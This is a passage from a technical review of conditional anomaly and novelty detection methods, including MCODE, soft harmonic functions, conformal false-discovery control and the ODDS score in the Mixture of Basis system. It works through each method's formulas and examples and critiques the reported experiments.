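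A detector that looks for a low joint probability P(x,y) can easily get such cases wrong, because that probability is also low for a rare input with a perfectly normal label. Hong and Hauskrecht (2016), in *Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data*, illustrate this with tagged images. The numbers below are invented:

| Subject of image | Tag | P(x) | P(y\|x) | P(x,y) |
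|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | "eclipse" | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Dog | "car" | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The joint probability makes the correctly tagged eclipse look more anomalous than the dog tagged as a car. The conditional probability reverses the order.

Hong and Hauskrecht's method, MCODE, handles inputs that have many yes-or-no labels, such as all the tags on an image. For each label, a logistic regression estimates its probability from the input and all the other labels. If ρ_i is the probability that the model gives to the observed value of label i, the detection score is

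−Σ w_i log ρ_i

The weight w_i is 1 divided by the average of 1 − ρ_i over the data, so labels that are hard to predict count for less. If this average is 0.05 for one label and 0.4 for another, the weights are 20 and 2.5. A value with a probability of 0.1 then adds 46 to the score for the first label but only 5.8 for the second. A local version averages over the 100 nearest examples instead, since a model may be reliable only for some inputs.

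To test this, they flipped some of the labels of 1% of the examples in eight datasets and ranked all examples by score. The comparison method, local outlier factor (LOF), looks for points in sparse regions of the joint space of inputs and labels. The table gives the average share of alerts that were correct when 10% of an altered example's labels were flipped:

| Data | LOF | MCODE, no weights | MCODE, local weights |
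|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames | 27% | 91% | 98% |
| Bird songs | 7% | 56% | 66% |
| Yeast genes | 8% | 45% | 63% |
| Emails | 3% | 23% | 39% |

The conditional approach is clearly better here, but the experiment changed only the labels, so it did not test combined shifts. Using the other labels as evidence can also make detection worse. On business news, doubling the share of flipped labels to 20% lowered the local version's result from 57% to 41%, while a version that ignored the other labels improved slightly, from 32% to 36%. A likely reason is that the extra flips corrupted the evidence for the remaining labels.

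### Isolated and boundary points

Judging whether a label is unusual requires enough similar examples to compare it with. Valko's dissertation includes a method designed around this problem. *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions* (Valko, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) also describes the problem, and distinguishes isolated points, which are far from most of the data, from fringe points, which lie on the boundary of a class. Both can look anomalous even if their labels are correct.

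The method links similar examples in a graph, with a weight w_ij that falls quickly as the distance between examples i and j grows. Each example has an observed label y_i of +1 or −1. The method infers a "soft" label ℓ_i for each example by minimising

Σ c(ℓ_i − y_i)² + Σ w_ij(ℓ_i − ℓ_j)² + Σ γℓ_i²

The first sum keeps soft labels close to the observed ones, and the second, over all linked pairs, keeps them close to the soft labels of similar examples. The third pulls soft labels towards zero, as if every example had a link of weight γ to an extra node with label 0, called a sink. The detection score is |ℓ_i − y_i|.

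If an example has label +1, all its neighbours are held at −1 and c = 1, then its soft label is (1 − d)/(1 + d + γ), where d is the total weight of its links.

| Example | Total link weight d | Score without sink | Score with γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a dense group | 50 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| Far from most data | 5 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| No neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

The sink lowers the remote example's score much more than the score of the example in the dense group. A score above 1 means that the neighbours' labels have outweighed the example's own, so an example with no neighbours cannot score above 1.

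This suits the search for wrong labels, but it also means that the method, by design, does not flag unfamiliar inputs. If a shift moved the inputs far from the old data and also changed how they relate to the labels, a changed label would get only a moderate score. A separate detector for P(X) would have to catch such cases.

Valko and colleagues tested the method on three artificial datasets after switching 3% of the labels. Its ranking agreed with the true ranking of anomalies on 81%, 82% and 63% of pairs, compared with 67%, 65% and 61% for a weighted nearest-neighbour method. They also used it to look for unusual decisions about lab tests and medication in the records of 4,486 hospital patients. Three clinicians judged each of 222 decisions, and the method identified the ones they considered anomalous better than a standard classifier did. A detector that only checked whether a patient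 was typical of those with the same decision had an AUROC below 55%.

### Prediction error in a robot's video

Prediction error can also work when the label is the next frame of a video, which arrives almost immediately. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) tested this on a walking robot that reads gauges with a camera. They trained one network on videos of successful inspections and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. Each network predicts a compressed representation of the next frame, and the latent prediction error is the difference between this prediction and the representation of the actual frame.

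A video's score under each network is its largest error. The threshold is a chosen quantile of the scores on separate calibration videos, so a 90% threshold accepts about 90% of them. The system recognises a success if only the success network's score is acceptable, and a known failure if only the failure network's score is. If neither is acceptable, it reports an anomaly. The test set contained 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 anomalies with glare, shadows or blur. The table shows the share of each group that the system classified correctly with several scores:

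| Score | Anomalies, 90% threshold | Failures, 90% threshold | Successes, 90% threshold | Anomalies, 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction error | 91% | 92% | 91% | 77% |
| Reconstruction error | 49% | 49% | 40% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Euclidean distance from the calibration mean | 55% | 81% | 40% | 38% |

Latent prediction error works well but is sensitive to the threshold. When Ho and colleagues raised the threshold to the highest calibration score, the system detected no anomalies. Reconstruction error did poorly because Nvidia's pretrained video compressor could reconstruct even the anomalous frames well. An autoencoder like the one in CLeaR would have the same weakness if it could accurately reconstruct weather that was absent from its training data.

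Ho and colleagues prefer latent prediction error to Mahalanobis distance, which they consider prone to overfitting the calibration videos. The accuracies alone do not support this preference. The Mahalanobis figures of exactly 90% cannot be shares of 45 or 37 videos, so they may come from a different test set. Decisions based on Mahalanobis distance also came six to nine seconds before a human observer's, in videos about ten seconds long, so they may reflect the scene in the opening frames rather than anything that went wrong later. The study covers only two sites and one month, which is too little data to show which score would work better elsewhere.

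The anomalies in this experiment were mostly changes in the camera images. Prediction error detected them well, which is further evidence that a large error can occur without a concept shift.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

When novel samples are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 samples are novel and a detector catches all of them, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also flags about 50 familiar samples, so 83% of its alarms are false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false.

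Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, present a method that limits this rate when searching for labels that are unusual given their inputs. It builds on conformal p-values, which rank a new sample's score among the scores of n familiar calibration samples:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 2 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new sample's score, the p-value is 0.03. For a familiar sample, the chance of a p-value this low is at most 3%, however poor the model is. This requires the new sample and the calibration samples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

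Ranking raw forecast errors in this way would still favour samples with noisy labels. The new method, DEL, therefore first measures how extreme each error is among calibration and test samples with similar inputs, adjusting the weights of the test samples to allow for novel ones. It then ranks this measure against the corresponding values for the calibration samples to get a p-value. Finally, it chooses which samples to flag so that the false discovery rate stays below a set limit.

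In a simulation, the noise had a standard deviation of 5/(1 + |x|), where x is one of ten inputs, and 20% of the test samples were novel. With prediction error as the score and a limit of 20%, DEL found 76% of the novel samples, an earlier localised method found 62%, and ordinary conformal p-values found 57%. When 10% of the test samples were novel, DEL found 12% of them.

On hourly bike rentals with artificially raised counts, DEL found 57% of the altered hours, compared with 39% and 26% for the other two methods. It also did best on house prices, but that test is less convincing because it is partly circular. Wu and colleagues defined the novel houses as those with the highest detection scores under a model trained on the full dataset.

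The guarantee assumes that P(X) has not changed, so it covers concept shifts but not combined ones. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the distribution of x changes as well. Moving its mean away from zero or increasing its variance did not raise the false discovery rate, but reducing its variance did, although the rate stayed close to the limit. This pattern follows from the noise formula, which makes noise strongest at x = 0. The first two changes mostly move the inputs to less noisy regions, where familiar samples have smaller errors, while reducing the variance concentrates them near x = 0. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the method can handle every covariate shift, particularly one that moves inputs to where the model forecasts badly.

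The method is also weaker for class labels. In a test with two classes, the novel samples had the two class probabilities swapped, so a class with a 90% probability at some input now had a probability of 10%. DEL still found fewer than half of the novel samples. A label with only two possible values carries little information, and swapping the probabilities barely changes them where both classes are about equally likely.

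## How can uncertainty and label likelihood be combined in one score?

Bayes' rule can combine uncertainty and label likelihood. The model's uncertainty sets the odds that an input is novel before its label arrives, and the label then raises or lowers those odds. Xu and colleagues designed ODDS on this principle for a system that mixes several basis models, each initially fitted to one task. The system uses the score to detect samples that fit none of these models, and adds a new basis model when it finds enough of them. They combined the two signals so that the score could handle both covariate and concept shifts.

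### The odds that a pair is novel

Let O mean that the pair (x,y) is out of distribution for the current basis models, and I that it is in distribution. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each once both x and y are available:

P(O|x,y) = P(y|O,x) P(O|x) / P(y|x)

P(I|x,y) = P(y|I,x) P(I|x) / P(y|x)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(y|x) and leaves the score:

ODDS = [P(y|O,x) / P(y|I,x)] × [P(O|x) / P(I|x)]

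The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which requires the label. The second is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the label arrives, which depend only on the input. Their product is the odds that the pair is novel, so a score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 75%. The default threshold of 1 corresponds to 50%, which is right if missing a novel sample is as bad as raising a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1.

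For any one input, the prior odds multiply the scores of all possible labels by the same number. This doesn't affect which labels look most unusual for that input, only how much evidence from the label is needed to trigger an alarm.

So far this is exact. The approximations begin when the system has to estimate the terms.

### How the system estimates each term

**The in-distribution likelihood, P(y|I,x),** is the highest likelihood that any basis model gives the observed label. Each basis model is an ensemble of four networks, and its forecast is the average of their four bell curves. A label therefore counts as familiar if any basis model gives it a high likelihood, even one for a different task. If the system has one basis model for a healthy turbine and another for an aged one, an output of 750 kW at 8 m/s is not novel, whichever turbine produced it. ODDS is meant to detect relations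 between inputs and labels that the system has not yet learned, so a switch between two learned relations should not trigger it.

**The out-of-distribution likelihood, P(y|O,x),** is harder to obtain, because ruling out the known models does not specify a distribution. Xu and colleagues fit an alternative model to recently observed data and use its likelihood for the label. Training from random weights would take more data than the system has, so they use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains on several tasks in advance to find initial weights that need only a little further training on a new task.

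**The prior, P(I|x).** For each basis model, the system divides the total variance of the ensemble's forecast by the average variance that its networks predict. The total is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, so this ratio is

s = 1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance

It equals 1 when all the networks predict the same mean. The four networks in the earlier example, with means of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a variance of 1 each, have s = 2.25. The system takes the lowest s among its basis models and converts it into a probability:

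P(I|x) = exp((1 − s)/η)

The constant η, called the temperature, makes the prior less sensitive to disagreement as it increases. Xu and colleagues set it to 10. Since P(O|x) = 1 − P(I|x), the prior odds are

P(O|x) / P(I|x) = exp((s − 1)/η) − 1

When the networks nearly agree, this is approximately (s − 1)/η.

### Five worked cases

The table shows the score for a familiar input with s = 1.05 and an unfamiliar one with s = 9, using η = 10.

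| Input | Prior odds | Observed label | Likelihood ratio | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.005 | 3 standard deviations from the basis forecast | 90 | 0.45 | No |
| Familiar | 0.005 | 4 standard deviations from the basis forecast | 2,981 | 14.9 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar | 1.23 | Fits the basis model better | 0.5 | 0.61 | No |
| Unfamiliar | 1.23 | Fits both models equally | 1 | 1.23 | Yes |
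| Unfamiliar | 1.23 | Fits the alternative model better | 7.3 | 8.9 | Yes |

In the first two rows, the alternative model's bell curve is centred on the label and is as wide as the basis model's. The likelihood ratio for a label z standard deviations from the basis forecast is then exp(z²/2), and the score passes 1 at z = 3.25.

The main strength of ODDS is that the label can override the uncertainty in either direction. In the second row, the input looks familiar, but the label is so far from the model's prediction that the pair counts as novel. In the third, the input looks unfamiliar, but the label supports the existing model, so ODDS raises no alarm.

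When a system is deciding whether it needs another model, it makes sense not to flag an unfamiliar input if the current model extrapolates to it correctly, because that model doesn't need replacing. But this means ODDS can miss a covariate shift, so a low score is not evidence that P(X) has stayed the same.

Uncertainty alone can trigger an alarm, but only if it is very high. When the likelihoods are equal, the score reaches 1 at s = 1 + 10 × log 2 = 7.9, where the epistemic variance is almost seven times the aleatoric variance.

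High epistemic uncertainty raises the prior odds, but it also widens the basis forecast, which makes a distant label less surprising. The likelihood ratio of 7.3 in the last row shows this second effect. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so that s = 9 gives the basis forecast a total standard deviation of 3. If each forecast is treated as a single bell curve, a label 4 units from the centre of the basis forecast and at the centre of the alternative forecast has a ratio of 3 × exp(16/18) = 7.3. At the familiar input, a label 4 units away gave a ratio of 2,981. The second effect is larger in this example, so the unfamiliar pair gets the lower score.

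### The cold day again

On the day at −15 °C, the five turbine networks had a total variance of 3,000 and an average predicted variance of 400. That gives s = 7.5 and prior odds of 0.92. Suppose the alternative model has already learned the turbine's output in such weather, with a standard deviation of 20 kW:

| Turbine | Output | Likelihood ratio | ODDS | Error above 40 kW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
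| Healthy | 877 kW | 3.3 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Aged | 827 kW | 3.9 | 3.6 | No |

ODDS flags both turbines, including the aged one that the error threshold misses, because the networks disagree and a better forecast is available. But the two scores are almost the same, so they don't show whether a shift is covariate or combined. No score could distinguish the two without old labels at −15 °C.

A user would learn more from the two factors reported separately than from their product. A high likelihood ratio with low prior odds suggests a concept shift, whereas high prior odds show that it was unclear from the old data what label to expect.

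### The ratio does not depend on the units

The value of a label likelihood depends on the label's units. The height of the forecast curve at 750 kW on the ordinary day was 0.0009 per kW, which is 0.9 per MW. A detector that flags likelihoods below 0.001 would raise an alarm if the power were in kilowatts but not if it were in megawatts. The likelihood ratio is about 23 in both cases, because the conversion multiplies its top and bottom by the same factor. The variance ratio s doesn't change either, so ODDS stays the same.

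Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how much can depend on such choices. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information in the data, yet it can give each point almost any density one likes. Even a perfect density model can therefore rank points by novelty in contradictory ways. A ratio of two densities is immune to this, because the change affects both equally. (In ODDS this protects the likelihood ratio even if one replaces power by its logarithm, but s can change, because a logarithm does not stretch all differences alike.)

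The drawback of a ratio, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, is that it requires an explicit guess about the distribution of anomalies. The guess in ODDS is that a novel sample will resemble other recent samples. This is suitable for a turbine that has aged or a robot that has started to climb a slope, but not for an isolated fault.

### Agreement between the networks can hide a concept shift

As the networks' predictions converge, s approaches 1 and the prior odds approach zero. A label at a familiar input must then supply more and more evidence. The table shows how far it must be from the basis forecast to set off an alarm, again if it lies at the centre of an equally wide alternative:

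| s | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio needed | Standard deviations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.051 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 1.05 | 0.0050 | 200 | 3.3 |
| 1.005 | 0.00050 | 2,000 | 3.9 |
| 1.0005 | 0.000050 | 20,000 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | None is enough | None is enough |

The last column rises slowly, so ODDS can still detect large concept shifts unless the agreement is perfect, but moderate shifts are harder to detect. On the ordinary day at 10 °C, the turbine networks have s = 1.01 and prior odds of 0.001. An aged turbine's output of 750 kW has a likelihood ratio of 23 even if the alternative model describes that turbine perfectly, so the score is only 0.023. Only an output below about 720 kW would set off an alarm, which happens in 6.5% of the aged turbine's readings. The simple error threshold of 40 kW caught 69% of the aged turbine's readings, though with many more false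 alarms.

More training data makes this worse. If a hundred times as much data reduces the epistemic variance to a hundredth, the likelihood ratio must be about a hundred times as large to compensate. More data ought to make a change in the relation between inputs and labels easier to detect, because the old relation is known more precisely.

This happens because the score estimates P(O|x) only from disagreement between networks, which cannot reveal a concept shift (a change in the labelling rule). The prior odds should therefore never fall below the odds of a concept shift at a familiar input, however closely the networks agree.

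Related methods include such a minimum. *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning* (Li, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) also multiplies a likelihood ratio by prior odds, but keeps those odds constant. *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (Harrison, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the task changes with a fixed probability at every step. Its method, MOCA, updates its estimate after the input arrives and again after the label, much as ODDS does. The first update needs a model of how the inputs are distributed under each task, which most regression models lack. ODDS uses disagreement instead.

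A minimum for P(O|x) would be easy to add to ODDS. With a minimum of 5%, the reading of 750 kW would score 1.2, and the share of the aged turbine's readings that set off an alarm would rise from 6.5% to 53%.

Collecting evidence over several readings would also help. Three independent readings of 750 kW have a combined likelihood ratio of about 12,000, which is enough to overcome prior odds of 0.001. Li, Boyd and colleagues warn that a method that decides at every step tends to miss changes when each step carries little signal. They instead keep several possible histories of changes and choose between them later. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach to model a real quadrotor that carries a swinging load and drops it in flight.

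### How much do ensembles disagree in practice?

Setting η = 10 can give very different prior odds in different applications. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles on graphs such as road networks and molecules. The epistemic variance was well below the aleatoric in every regression task, so s would be below 2 and the prior odds below 0.11. They contrast this with an earlier computer-vision result in which the epistemic part was about five times the aleatoric on familiar data. That corresponds to s = 6 and prior odds of 0.65, so ODDS would start with a 39% probability that a familiar image was novel.

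Disagreement may also stay low when it should rise. Vieira and colleagues found that under covariate shift on two of their datasets, the networks still largely agreed even though their errors grew. They trace this partly to the design of graph networks, which combine information from neighbouring nodes and so tend to give neighbours similar predictions. Because all the networks fit the training nodes and their predictions change little between neighbours, they cannot disagree much at other nodes well connected to the training nodes. On such data, ODDS would have to rely almost entirely on the label.

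Larger models can have the same problem. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 image classifiers into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured how much the groups disagreed. As the groups grew, their disagreement about novel images collapsed, because averages of many networks resemble each other. Kirsch suspects that a wide network averages internally in a similar way. In experiments with handwritten digits, wider networks also disagreed less, with about the same accuracy.

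However, those wider networks were slightly better at recognizing pictures of clothing as novel. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it can stay high while they all shrink. ODDS is more sensitive to the shrinking because it puts the values themselves into a formula with a fixed η. Anyone who changes the size of the networks would have to choose η again.

### Choosing the best basis model twice

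ODDS takes the highest likelihood and the lowest uncertainty, but these may come from different basis models. Suppose basis model A is confident at some input, with s = 1.05, but the label is four standard deviations from its forecast. Basis model B is unsure, with s = 9, and its wide forecast gives the same label a moderate likelihood. The numbers are those of the worked cases:

| Basis models in the system | Likelihood ratio | Prior odds | Score |
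|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 2,981 | 0.005 | 14.9 |
| B only | 7.3 | 1.23 | 8.9 |
| A and B | 7.3 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

Either model alone raises an alarm, but the two together do not, because the system combines B's likelihood with A's confidence, as if a single model were both confident and roughly right. A simple correction would be to compute a complete score for each basis model and use the lowest, which here is 8.9.

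Xu and colleagues call it conservative to take the lowest uncertainty, and doing so does make the system less likely to add models it may not need. But this effect can grow as the system adds models. An extra basis model can raise the highest likelihood and lower the smallest s, but never the reverse, so with the same alternative model, a pair's score can only stay the same or fall as the set grows.

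### Has the alternative model already used the label?

Xu and colleagues fit the alternative model to "recently observed data" but do not say whether this includes the sample under test. If it does, the comparison is unfair, because the alternative model has been trained on that sample's label and the basis models have not.

In the extreme case, the alternative model trains on that sample alone and reproduces its label exactly. If the forecasts are equally wide, the likelihood ratio is then always at least 1, so every input with s above 7.9 triggers an alarm, whatever its label.

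Larger samples reduce the bias. Suppose nothing has changed, the noise has a known standard deviation, and the alternative predicts the average of the last n labels. If the label under test is one of them, the average likelihood ratio is n/(n − 1), which is infinite for one label, 1.25 for five and 1.05 for twenty. If the alternative uses only earlier labels, the average ratio is exactly 1.

That last result holds for any alternative chosen without the label under test. If p₀ is the true density and p₁ the alternative, the average of p₁/p₀ over data from p₀ is

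∫ p₀(y) × p₁(y)/p₀(y) dy = ∫ p₁(y) dy = 1

When labels follow p₀, the likelihood ratio p₁/p₀ averages 1, or less if p₁ gives some probability to labels that p₀ rules out. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) uses this to build tests that need very few assumptions. It fits the alternative on one part of the data and computes the ratio on the rest. Because the ratio is never negative and averages at most 1 under p₀, it exceeds 1/α with probability at most α, which limits false alarms. For streams, the paper fits the alternative to earlier samples only.

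If ODDS followed the same rule, its false-alarm rate at an input could not exceed the prior odds there, which is 0.5% for s = 1.05. Taking the highest basis likelihood would preserve this limit as long as one of the basis models was correct, because it can only lower the ratio. The basis models are trained networks and only approximately correct, so the limit would be approximate too. At s = 9 the limit has no effect, because the prior odds exceed 1.

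Because the alternative leaves out the current label, it responds late to a shift. Suppose it predicts the average of the ten previous labels, and a concept shift moves the labels by four standard deviations at a familiar input with s = 1.05. The first shifted label gets a score of 0.005, because the alternative still describes the old data. The score reaches 0.84 once four of the ten previous labels are shifted, and 2.0 once five are. A shorter window would respond sooner but give a noisier alternative. MOCA avoids choosing a single window by maintaining a separate version of its model for each possible time since the last change, an idea from *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007). It tests each label against versions fitted only to earlier data.

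### When neither model fits

A likelihood ratio compares how well two models fit a label, so it can miss a label that both fit badly. Suppose the basis model forecasts 800 kW, the alternative forecasts 750 kW, and a faulty meter reads 1,000 kW. With a standard deviation of 20 kW, the reading is 10 standard deviations from the basis forecast and 12.5 from the alternative. The score is practically zero because the basis model fits the reading much better than the alternative does. An ordinary error threshold would catch this reading, so it would be useful to add one to ODDS.

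On an unfamiliar input, the basis model can also seem good only because the alternative is poor. A likelihood ratio of 0.5 may mean that the basis model extrapolates well, or that the alternative has had too little data to learn anything.

Another way to handle the alternative is to average its likelihood over many possible parameter values. A comparison of two such averages is called a Bayes factor. Averaging removes the unfair advantage of fitting the alternative to the label after the fact, but someone must decide in advance how large a change to expect, and the result depends on that choice. For example, take a label four standard deviations from the old forecast. An alternative centred on the label gives a ratio of 2,981. If the new mean is instead drawn from a bell curve around the old one, the ratio is 274 when that curve's standard deviation is 10 times the forecast's, and only 30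 when it is 100 times the forecast's. *Partially Observable Online Change Detection via Smooth-Sparse Decomposition* (2020) notes this sensitivity to the assumed distribution of parameters, so its change-detection method, which starts from Bayes factors, averages over that distribution after updating it with the data.

### Is P(I|x) really a probability?

The exponential formula gives numbers between 0 and 1 that fall as disagreement rises, but these aren't necessarily calibrated probabilities. If they were, about 90% of inputs with s = 2.05, which the formula maps to 0.9, would be in distribution. The method doesn't ensure this, and Xu and colleagues call the result "a probability-like measure".

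Other formulas would be just as natural, such as P(I|x) = 1/s, the aleatoric share of the total variance. The prior odds would then be s − 1, or 0.05 for the familiar input and 8 for the unfamiliar one. In the worked cases, the familiar pair with a label three standard deviations off would score 4.5 instead of 0.45, and the unfamiliar pair that fits the basis model better would score 4 instead of 0.61, which would change both decisions.

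The formula also does not account for how often novel inputs occur. Suppose a value of s around 9 is 100 times as common among novel inputs as among familiar ones. The odds that an input with this value is novel are then 11 if one input in ten is novel, but 0.1 if only one in a thousand is. ODDS uses 1.23 in both cases.

Dividing by the aleatoric variance makes sense because a disagreement of 2 kW hardly matters when the noise is 20 kW. But it also means that s rises when the noise falls, even if the networks disagree no more than before. If the networks' means have a standard deviation of 2 kW, s is 1.01 where the noise is 20 kW and 2 where the noise is 2 kW, as it might be in strong winds that keep the turbine at full power. The prior odds then rise from 0.001 to 0.11.

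An ensemble of four networks gives a rough estimate of s. Suppose the networks' predictions at some input follow a normal distribution whose variance is eight times the noise variance, so that s would be 9 with a very large ensemble. In 90% of ensembles of four, the estimate would lie between 1.7 and 16.6, and the prior odds between 0.07 and 3.8. Taking the lowest of several such estimates also biases the result downward, because it favours basis models whose networks happen to agree.

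One could calibrate the prior by leaving some tasks out of training and counting how often each value of s occurs on their inputs and on familiar ones. These counts and an estimate of how often new tasks appear would give the prior odds without an exponential or a temperature. The counts would be reliable only for new tasks whose inputs differ from the training data in much the same way as those of the tasks left out.

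## What have experiments with the combined score shown?

Xu and colleagues found that the system containing ODDS predicted better than competing methods in most of their tests. It also created fewer models than the one competing method that adds models while running. They did not measure how well ODDS itself detects novel samples, and no later work appears to have done so.

### The Mixture of Basis system

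Xu and colleagues built their system, Mixture of Basis, for streams of data in which the task changes abruptly at unknown times. A task is one particular relation P(Y|X), such as that of a healthy turbine. With K basis models b₁, …, b_K, the forecast is

P(y|x,z) = w₁(z) b₁(y|x) + … + w_K(z) b_K(y|x)

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. They depend only on z, a latent variable of 32 numbers that represents the current task. Nobody tells the system what z is, so it has to infer it from the stream:

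1. It predicts the current z from the previous one.
2. It computes the weights and uses them to forecast y from x.
3. When y arrives, it corrects z in the light of x and y.
4. It updates its networks, computes ODDS for the pair, and stores the pair in a buffer if the score is above 1.

Suppose one basis model forecasts 800 kW for a healthy turbine and another forecasts 750 kW for an aged one. Weighting them 0.6 and 0.4 gives a forecast of 780 kW, so the system can forecast the output of a partly worn turbine without a third model.

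Before deployment, the system trains on recordings, some already divided into tasks and some not. Training all the basis models together made them too similar, so Xu and colleagues first train one for each known task. When the buffer holds more than 20 flagged samples, the system trains a new ensemble of four networks on them, adds it as a basis model and empties the buffer.

Flagged samples stay in the buffer until it fills, so false alarms accumulate. If ODDS flags 1% of familiar samples, about 2,100 familiar samples are enough to produce a new basis model even when there is no new task. CLeaR's novelty buffers have the same weakness.

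ODDS also tests the basis models one at a time, although the forecast mixes them. Suppose two of them forecast 600 and 800 kW, each with a standard deviation of 20 kW, and a new task has a mean of 700 kW. Equal weights give a point forecast of exactly 700. But a label of 700 is five standard deviations from either basis forecast, so an equally wide alternative centred on it has a likelihood ratio of about 270,000, and even prior odds of 0.001 give a score of 270. The system may therefore add a model for a task whose average it already predicts. (The extra model would still improve the predicted distribution, which has a hump at 600, another at 800 and almost nothing between them.)

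### MOLe and the single-model baselines

The main competing method is MOLe (meta-learning for online learning), from *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (Nagabandi, Finn and Levine, 2018). It also keeps several models and starts new ones from weights learned with MAML, but it predicts with only the most probable model instead of mixing them.

To decide whether a sample belongs to a new task, MOLe multiplies each model's likelihood by a prior called the Chinese restaurant process. If n_i of the previous t − 1 samples belong to task i, the priors are

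P(task i) = n_i / (t − 1 + α)

P(new task) = α / (t − 1 + α)

Nagabandi and colleagues set α to 1. MOLe adds a model when a new task is more probable than every existing one. Suppose that 60 of the first 99 samples belong to task A and 39 to task B. The priors are then 0.60 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.01 for a new task, so the new model's likelihood must be more than 60 times A's and 39 times B's. After 9,900 samples in the same proportions, it must be more than about 6,000 times A's.

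ODDS differs mainly in its prior odds, which depend on how unfamiliar the input is and not on how many samples the system has processed.

In its robot experiments, MOLe also evaluates 16 consecutive transitions together. A label that lies one standard deviation from the centre of the old forecast and at the centre of an equally wide new one is only 1.6 times as likely under the new forecast, but 16 such labels together are about 3,000 times as likely. It also fits the candidate model to nearby data separate from the data used to evaluate it, a precaution that ODDS may lack.

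The other two baselines each keep a single model. "MAML k-shot" starts from the meta-learned weights at every step and adapts them to the latest k samples. "MAML continuous" keeps updating its current weights and may forget earlier tasks. Neither detects shifts, so comparisons with them give an idea of how much detection helps.

### The tests and their results

Xu and colleagues used three sets of tasks. The last column is an interpretation of their design:

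| Domain | What differs between tasks | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, 10 tasks | Random networks set the mean and noise of y for each x between −1 and 1 | Concept shift only |
| HalfCheetah with clipped joints, 8 tasks | One or two actuators can use only a third of their normal range | Probably combined |
| HalfCheetah on icy slopes, 4 training tasks and a new one in use | Slope and friction of the ground | Probably combined |

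The experiments used three partitions of the tasks in each domain, each making a different set of tasks available for training. Two tasks always had labelled recordings, and two or three more appeared in the undivided recordings. The test stream included tasks that were absent from training. Every test was repeated with ten random seeds.

These are the regression results, averaged over the partitions. The last column leaves out the part of the error that comes from noise in the labels:

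| Method | Mean squared error | Standard deviation | Error without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Basis | 21.5 | 1.4 | 15.2 |
| MOLe | 22.4 | 1.2 | 16.1 |
| MAML continuous | 22.8 | 2.0 | 16.5 |
| MAML k-shot | 24.1 | 2.3 | 17.9 |

Mixture of Basis has the lowest error, but its advantage over MOLe is only 4%. If the standard deviations describe ten independent runs, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues call the improvement significant. Comparing runs with the same seed, or pooling the partitions, might support that, but these averages do not. Even MAML continuous, which uses one model and no detector, comes within about 6% of the best result. All four methods typically miss the true mean by about 4, so there was plenty of room for a larger improvement.

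The difference in the number of models is much clearer:

| Domain | Method | Partition 1 | Partition 2 | Partition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Mixture of Basis | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Regression | MOLe | 12.0 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Clipped joints | Mixture of Basis | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Clipped joints | MOLe | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Icy slopes | Mixture of Basis | 13.4 | 14.8 | 2.0 |
| Icy slopes | MOLe | 26.5 | 52.8 | 9.2 |

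In the regression experiments, MOLe created more models than there were tasks, while Mixture of Basis created about three for ten tasks. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that mixing lets the system reuse what it has learned. That is plausible, but the number would also be low if the detector missed new tasks.

On the clipped-joint tasks, Mixture of Basis had a lower error than MOLe only in the first partition, where it also had more models. Xu and colleagues point out that the first partition's two labelled tasks each clip a single actuator, whereas the others clip two. Models of single faults may work better as components of a mixture.

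On icy slopes, the system had a lower error than all the baselines. But in the third partition it averaged 2.0 models, and it starts with two basis models. If the count includes those two, ODDS added almost no models, even though the test terrain was new, and the low error was due to the rest of the system. One of the two starting models had learned an icy slope, which may have been close enough to the test terrain. In the other partitions, the icy model had learned only flat ground, and the system ended up with 13 to 15 models. It is hard to tell whether that is too many, because nobody knows how many the mixed slopes require.

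MOLe's totals also depend on how it is run. In Nagabandi and colleagues' own experiments, it used a single model for all the slopes that HalfCheetah crossed. Xu and colleagues used icy terrain. They first ran MOLe on the training recordings and carried over every model it created there. They do not report their value of α, which affects how readily MOLe adds models.

### Why these results say little about detection

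The prediction error depends on the whole system, including the mixing, the ensembles and the offline training. Xu and colleagues did not test the system with one of ODDS's two factors removed, or with another detector in place of ODDS and everything else unchanged, so their results don't show what ODDS itself contributes.

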